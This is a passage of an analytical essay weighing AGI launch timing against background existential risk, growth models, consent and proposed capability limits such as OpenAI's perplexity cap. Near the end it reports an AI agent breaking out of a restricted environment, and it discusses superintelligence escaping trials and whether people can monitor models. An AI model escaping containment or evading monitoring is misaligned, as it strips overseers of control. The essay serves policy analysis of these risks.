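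The background risk also includes dangers beyond these two. Ord puts the total existential risk over the century at one in six, with AI at about one in ten. That leaves roughly 7% for everything else, including unforeseen dangers, or about 0.07% a year. Binder's 0.1% is therefore reasonable for someone who shares Ord's worries but far too high for someone who agrees with the superforecasters.

Disasters that most people survive are much more likely than extinction. The superforecasters put the chance that nuclear weapons kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4%, and the nuclear specialists put it at 8%. Some forecasters argued that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and spare places like remote Pacific islands. They disagreed widely about how severe a nuclear winter would be. For someone counting future generations, such a war matters most if the survivors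 never recover.

Institutions have a mixed record on these dangers. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judges that nuclear risk has risen since he wrote his book. Russia invaded Ukraine, and New START, the main remaining treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was due to expire in early 2026 with no further extension possible. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, stopped funding it. Covid also lowered Ord's opinion of the World Health Organization and the main American public health agency. Yet several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, while the previous record for a vaccine was, by his account, ten years.

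Much could be done without AGI. Ord is enthusiastic about better air filtration, germicidal ultraviolet light, and genetic sequencing that could detect a new pathogen in waste water before anyone knows of an outbreak. In a study by the Open Nuclear Network (2024), the median participant thought that a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of nuclear catastrophe, so preventing one would be a large gain. In a forecasting survey described by the Belfer Center, the most promising policy was a system for several countries to communicate in a crisis. If measures like these halved a background risk of 0.1%, the best wait would lengthen from 39 to 46 years.

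The case for hurrying is that AGI might do this job better. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that a superintelligence could reduce most other existential risks, including those from synthetic biology and from molecular nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule. Delay would then tend to raise the total risk if the other dangers together are larger than the danger from AI, and lower it if AI is the larger danger, as it is on most of the estimates above.

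In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen doubts that the other dangers would shrink, because even a superintelligence that stayed under human control would give people enormous power and make dangerous technologies easier to create. If a successful launch left a 10% chance of a later catastrophe, every launch date would be 10% less valuable. The best date in Binder's model would stay the same, but never launching would look better by comparison, provided people could eventually make the world safe by themselves.

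### The time of perils

In Binder's model, if the background risk of extinction stays constant, humanity is certain to die out eventually unless AGI brings lasting safety. At a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving another thousand years and almost no chance of surviving ten thousand. If AI safety also made no progress, the best choice in the model would be to launch AGI at once, even at a 99% risk of extinction, because any chance of lasting safety is better than certain extinction.

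A permanent danger also undermines Bostrom's argument for caution. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the higher we think existential risk is, the less valuable it may be to reduce it. If every century carried a 20% risk, humanity would survive four more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk altogether would add only one. Reducing the risk today has astronomical value only if the danger later falls to almost nothing.

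The "time of perils" hypothesis, which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit, holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a lasting low level if humanity survives the present period. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* describes a version in which aligned AI ends the dangerous period and helps people settle other worlds. Thorstad finds the hypothesis poorly supported.

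Economic growth could also reduce existential risk in the long run. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, suggested that humanity may be advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. In his model, existential risk first rises with growth and then falls. Faster growth increases the risk at first but improves the chance of long-term survival.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, developed this into a simpler model. The yearly risk is proportional to

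L^α × x^β,

where L is the level of technology and x is the share of potential output that people consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by spending it or by banning dangerous ways of producing things. In the main simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people devote all the extra output to safety, x halves, so the risk changes by a factor of 2 × 1/4 and ends up half as large.

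While people are poor, they consume everything they produce and the risk rises. As they get richer, they value staying alive more relative to extra consumption, so they give up a growing share of output for safety. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if risk aversion, γ, is above 1. The strong risk aversion that made Jones's planner refuse AI therefore also makes a rich society willing to give up output for safety.

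In the simulation, the yearly risk is 0.1% today, rises for about 25 years and then falls. Humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping suddenly to the technology of ten years from now would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip a dangerous decade.

AGI differs from such a jump because it could add a risk of its own and reduce other dangers. Skipping ten years avoids about 1.1% of risk, so if AGI brought only the same progress, a transition risk above 1.1% would make survival less likely. If AGI immediately ended every other danger, the cutoff would be 35%, since the baseline chance of survival is 65%. Neither cutoff is in the paper, and its 65% covers dangerous technology in general, perhaps including AI. But by these cutoffs, AGI would have to do much more than speed up progress to justify a large risk.

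Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the effect of faster growth is ambiguous when the danger comes from introducing a technology rather than from having it. They assume that governments choose the best policy, and they don't offer the model as an argument against regulation. A severe and lasting policy failure could make slower progress safer.

According to a *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad's main objection to the earlier version was that it treated consumption as the source of danger, when the worst risks probably come from technology. The 2024 version makes risk depend directly on technology, which its authors believe answers his criticism. It still needs β to be larger than α, so that safety efforts can outpace new dangers, and nobody has shown that this holds for engineered viruses or AI. Growiec and Prettner consider AI-driven growth that increases the danger while nothing is done to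 reduce it. Even if the danger eventually levels off, a planner with γ above 1 tolerates very little of it, however fast the economy grows.

### If AI replaced humanity

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, thinks Bostrom's 2003 argument applies better to asteroids than to AI. A large enough asteroid could permanently end intelligent life on Earth. AI that killed everyone would presumably survive, and it might build its own civilisation and settle the stars. Barnett agrees that this would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive. But the immense future Bostrom wants to protect could still happen, with AI living in it instead of people.

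If so, the comparison is between people AI might kill and people it might save. Barnett would accept a year's delay to lower extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to lower it by one. With 8.2 billion people alive and 62 million dying each year, the first delay would prevent 820 million expected deaths, while at most 62 million people would die whom AI could have saved. The second would prevent 82 million, while at most 620 million would die whom AI could have saved. The actual losses from delay would be smaller because AI wouldn't prevent every death. On Bostrom's reckoning, both delays would be well worth accepting.

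One reply is that Bostrom's definition of existential risk already covers replacement by AI. The definition includes anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth, so a worthless AI civilisation would be an existential catastrophe even if it filled the galaxy. The dispute is therefore about whether the AIs' lives would have value.

AI successors might have no moral value if they weren't conscious. Bostrom has called such a future "a Disneyland without children". Barnett answers that there is no good reason to think only biological brains can produce experiences that matter. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks computers can never be conscious, but it doesn't show that a particular AI would be, because consciousness might depend on how a system works as well as on how intelligent it is. Even conscious successors could have goals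 that leave little room for anything good, or could create suffering on a vast scale.

Barnett's objection permits very large risks only if the successors would almost certainly be about as valuable as we are. With success worth 100 and the baseline 90, the cutoff formula gives 10% if an AI takeover is worth nothing. Someone who thinks the successors' civilisation is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing should value a takeover at 50, which raises the cutoff to 20%. If a takeover were worth 80, the cutoff would be 50%, and if it were worth 90 or more, any risk would be acceptable. If the successors mostly suffered, the cutoff would fall below 10%.

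Barnett also argues that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years, given that experts can't agree about the effects of housing policy over twenty. Anyone who justifies a delay by its effect on the far future would have to show that the delay changes that future permanently and doesn't just postpone a world run by AI. This is a strong objection to claims about the details of the far future. But extinction is permanent, and if the first superintelligence could preserve its goals indefinitely, a delay that improved those goals would also have a permanent effect.

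He doubts that a delay would achieve this. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and he expects AI to improve in the same way. That works as long as people survive the failures they learn from. In Binder's model, even very slow progress before launch would justify waiting. If the AI risk is 50% and the background risk is 0.1% a year, waiting is better whenever safety research can reduce the AI risk by more than 0.1% of its current level each year.

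## Who decides: waiting to learn, consent and agreed limits

Aeroplanes became safer partly because airlines could ground a faulty design and keep flying the others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly a society should adopt a technology that it may be unable to give up later. They conclude that adoption should usually start slowly and speed up only once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

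### The value of waiting to learn

In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new one is dangerous. If it is, a disaster will eventually show this, and some of the sectors already using it will be unable to switch back. Secondary schools, for instance, might not be able to get rid of chatbots even after it was clear that students were learning less.

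An invented example with two periods shows why waiting can be better. Suppose that in each period the new technology brings a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 30 if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 20%. People find out which it is at the end of the first period, whether or not they have adopted it. If they adopt it in the first period, they cannot give it up in the second.

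Adopting now is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4. That is more than nothing, so a simple comparison of costs and benefits would approve it. Waiting gives up the first period's gain, but people then adopt the technology only if it is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Changing the assumptions gives:

| Situation | Adopt now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is permanent and people learn while they wait | 4 | 8 |
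| People can switch back after the first period | 10 | 8 |
| Waiting teaches people nothing | 4 | 2 |
| Harm is permanent, people learn, and gains and losses double in the second period | 6 | 16 |

The paper's most surprising result, illustrated in the last row, is that faster improvement is a reason to adopt a technology more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power. In Acemoglu and Lensman's main example, the chance of danger starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

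By the paper's formula, the estimated chance of danger falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 uneventful years and 3% after 40. Meanwhile, a sector stuck with a harmful technology would suffer growing damage. At the paper's discount rate of 4%, damage that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71, or 500 if it grows by 3.8%. A few years' delay loses little by comparison, because most of the technology's value lies far in the future.

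If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, however, faster growth favours faster adoption, though some delay is still best. Adoption can also be faster if regulation can prevent misuse. The model requires growth to stay below the discount rate of 4%, so it can't be applied directly to a takeoff in which output grows by 10 or 30% a year.

Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that people learn about the danger equally fast no matter how few of them use the technology. If they can learn about it only by using the technology, waiting achieves nothing and a trial is better. In the two-period example, adopting the technology in a tenth of the economy would be worth 7.6, nearly as much as waiting for free information. But a trial works only if it can contain the damage. We can reasonably hope for that with chatbots in schools, but much less so with a superintelligence that might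 escape.

Companies will tend to adopt too quickly, since other people bear much of the harm. A company that bore only a third of the losses in the example would value adopting now at 12 and waiting at 8. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each use according to the harm the company ignores, or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until people know more. A uniform tax would slow everyone down, but the wrong companies might still adopt first. For example, a social media company could profit from spreading disinformation that would be disastrous for a democracy.

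In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. That is plausible when a court can still hear the case and the company can still pay, but neither would be possible after human extinction.

### When a rival will not wait

Waiting is harder to justify for a country with a rival, because the baseline may then be a world with the rival's AGI. Suppose two countries face the same choice, and each values the outcomes like this:

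| | The rival waits | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| We wait | 90 | 70 |
| We build | 85 | 75 |

Both countries would most like both to wait, which gives them 90 each. But a country that expects its rival to build should build too, because it gets 75 by building and only 70 by waiting. Both can therefore end up building and getting 75, even though each would rather wait if the other did.

An agreement can restore the better baseline, in which the rival waits. With these values, a country should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to wait. Inspections that raised its estimate from 40% to 60% would lead it to wait, even without any threat of punishment.

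If building alone were worth 95, each side would do better to build whether or not its rival did, and inspections would not be enough. The agreement would also need a penalty worth more than 5, such as losing access to advanced chips. Which case applies depends largely on how dangerous the leaders think AGI is. A leader who expects AGI to kill everyone sees no gain in building it first, while one who puts the risk at 2% may think building it first is worth breaking the agreement. Evidence that AGI is dangerous could therefore make an agreement easier to keep as well as more desirable.

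Bostrom describes a pause that needs no agreement, in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions and resumes when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at only a few months. If American and Chinese projects were level, he thinks both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

### Whose consent?

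Even if governments agreed to build AGI, the people who would bear the risk might not. In a 2025 paper on the ethics of risking everything, Haggstrom argues that building superintelligence requires informed consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population".

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, similarly calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI.

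The institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults at about the same time. In it, 64% wanted superhuman AI either held back until "proven safe and controllable" or never developed, and 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The 64% combines people who want to wait with people who want a permanent ban. It also doesn't show how much risk they would accept, since people can mean different things by "proven".

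In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. They might have answered differently if asked about a later cure for their own disease, which sounds much more painful than slower development. Both polls were also taken before the advances of 2026, in a country with only about 4% of the world's people.

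In Bostrom's case for launching early, the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain, so a vote could let healthy people block something that others urgently need. This conflict is smaller than one might expect in his simplest model. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years for someone with 40 years left to live and 12.7 years for someone with 60. Getting nearly all adults to agree might therefore add only three or four years. Those years still matter to someone who expects to live another ten, who on the model's assumptions has only about a 28% chance of surviving a wait of 12.7 years.

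People who are dying have a weaker claim to risk everyone's lives than to risk their own. The poor have the most to gain only if they receive the benefits, and launching AGI without their consent would not guarantee that.

Informed consent would be difficult to get because experts disagree so widely about the risk that nobody could tell voters what they were accepting. Governments could instead hold a vote on the highest risk people would accept. They would then need a credible way to show that a system's risk was below that level.

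### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

AI companies have begun to propose limits themselves. The Decoder reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had raised the idea of an international body that could slow AI development, a few days after Anthropic called for an option to pause. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, went further and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

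OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

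OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. One takes the probability the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next, and calculates

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p).

A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. The logarithm of perplexity is called the pretraining loss because companies measure it after a model has learned to predict text and before reinforcement learning trains it to solve problems and follow instructions.

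Loss has kept falling even as many other tests have become too easy for models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used OpenAI's published figures for 13 of its models and found that loss, measured as log-perplexity, had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then. A limit set 0.1 below the present level would have taken four and a half years to reach at the old pace but would take about eight months at the new one, so companies would have much less time to prepare their safeguards.

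Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference.

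Kaplan also objects that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a year under the limit would still bring about six months of ordinary progress, and it could bring more because companies would have a new reason to concentrate on methods the limit didn't cover.

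Companies could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit if an outside body judged compliance, though they would prefer a limit that also restricted research into better training methods.

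Perplexity has another weakness as a limit on how far AI may exceed people. Language models already predict text better than people do, so companies can use perplexity to tell which of two models is ahead, but they would need other tests to measure how far either is ahead of a person, let alone a university or a government.

As Constantin notes, the proposal also leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because publishing the figures has already helped. Rivals who know more about each other's progress have less need to assume the worst. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub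 Pachocki, as saying that the figures show competitors where the company stands, but that shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify this.

Both companies have also slowed down on their own. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September, when an AI agent broke out of a restricted environment. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic is delaying its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If safety research reduced risk by 10% a year, a six-week delay would lower a 50% risk to about 49.4%. Longer delays would hurt a company whose rivals kept going, which is why OpenAI wants common rules.

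Governments could make such rules compulsory. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which has become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, while Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast abilities grow, the provision closest to what OpenAI proposes. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

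### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several involve AI development moving underground, to less cooperative countries, or, if national security work is exempt, to the military, where it would get less public scrutiny. Countries might also cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating. An agreement that covered military projects and required inspections of the largest data centres could reduce these dangers. But inspection would become harder over time, since better methods might eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers.

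Calling for a pause could also discredit the people who ask for it. If a pause came too early, the public might decide it was pointless and refuse a more useful one later. If governments ignored the warnings and nothing terrible happened, people might stop listening. Badly written rules could add a lot of paperwork without improving safety, and an angry campaign could make AI companies unite against their critics. Tying a pause to something people can check, such as whether they can still monitor what a model is doing, would help with the timing. No rule can guarantee that a warning will look justified afterwards, especially if people act on it and prevent the disaster.

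The danger may also build up during the pause. If chips and training methods keep improving, AI could advance very suddenly when work resumes. Suppose a dangerous level of ability is three years away, and a two-year pause is followed by progress at twice the usual speed. AI then reaches that level after three and a half years, only six months later than it would have without the pause, and people have half as long to get used to each advance. At three times the usual speed, the pause would gain no time. Larsen and colleagues reply that stored-up progress makes a pause harmful only if the later rush outweighs the time gained, and that governments could lift the limits gradually.

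Finally, a pause might last too long or need too much power to enforce. A strong surveillance system could outlive its purpose, and a temporary ban could become permanent, which Bostrom suggests might happen even if nobody intended it. The people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, and so prefer to wait a few decades. By then, others like them would be in charge and would also prefer to wait. With an expiry date, each generation of leaders would have to defend a further delay, but rivals would also have a date to prepare for.

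These risks are serious, but Bostrom gives no probabilities for them, and some exclude each other. For example, a pause that everyone evades can't also deprive humanity of superintelligence for ever. He also recognises that even a failed campaign might bring more money for safety research. The risks he lists support short, verifiable pauses better than they support having no pause.

### Could institutions that can't agree manage AGI?

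People who want to build AGI often argue that governments will never agree to wait. If that is true, the same governments will have to keep AGI from terrorists, stop a small group from using it to seize power, and share its benefits. Governments' failure to agree to wait would be evidence that they might fail at these tasks too.

Suppose institutions are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Competent institutions have an 80% chance of agreeing on limits and a 5% chance of letting AGI end in catastrophe. Incompetent ones have a 20% chance of agreeing and a 30% chance of catastrophe. The overall risk of catastrophe is 17.5%. If institutions fail to agree, the chance that they are competent falls to 20% and the risk rises to 25%. If AGI is worth building only when the risk is below 20%, the failure to agree would change the decision from building it to not building it.

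An advocate can answer that agreement is the harder task because every serious rival must join, while a single careful country might manage AGI well if it got there first. That is a fair reply if one country has a secure lead. But if five developers each launched a system with an independent 5% risk, the total risk would be about 23%, and the least careful developer could make it much higher. Bostrom also hopes that superintelligence would help countries avoid war and foresee the results of their decisions, but that help would arrive only after a successful launch.

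Institutions can also become more capable before anyone has to decide. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build up their capacity now, because acting too early can produce bad rules and waiting too long can leave no chance to act. OpenAI likewise warns that time is running out before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it. Much of this capacity would be useful whichever way the decision went, since inspectors could make a pause possible by checking whether data centres are idle, or make a launch less dangerous by testing a model's safeguards.
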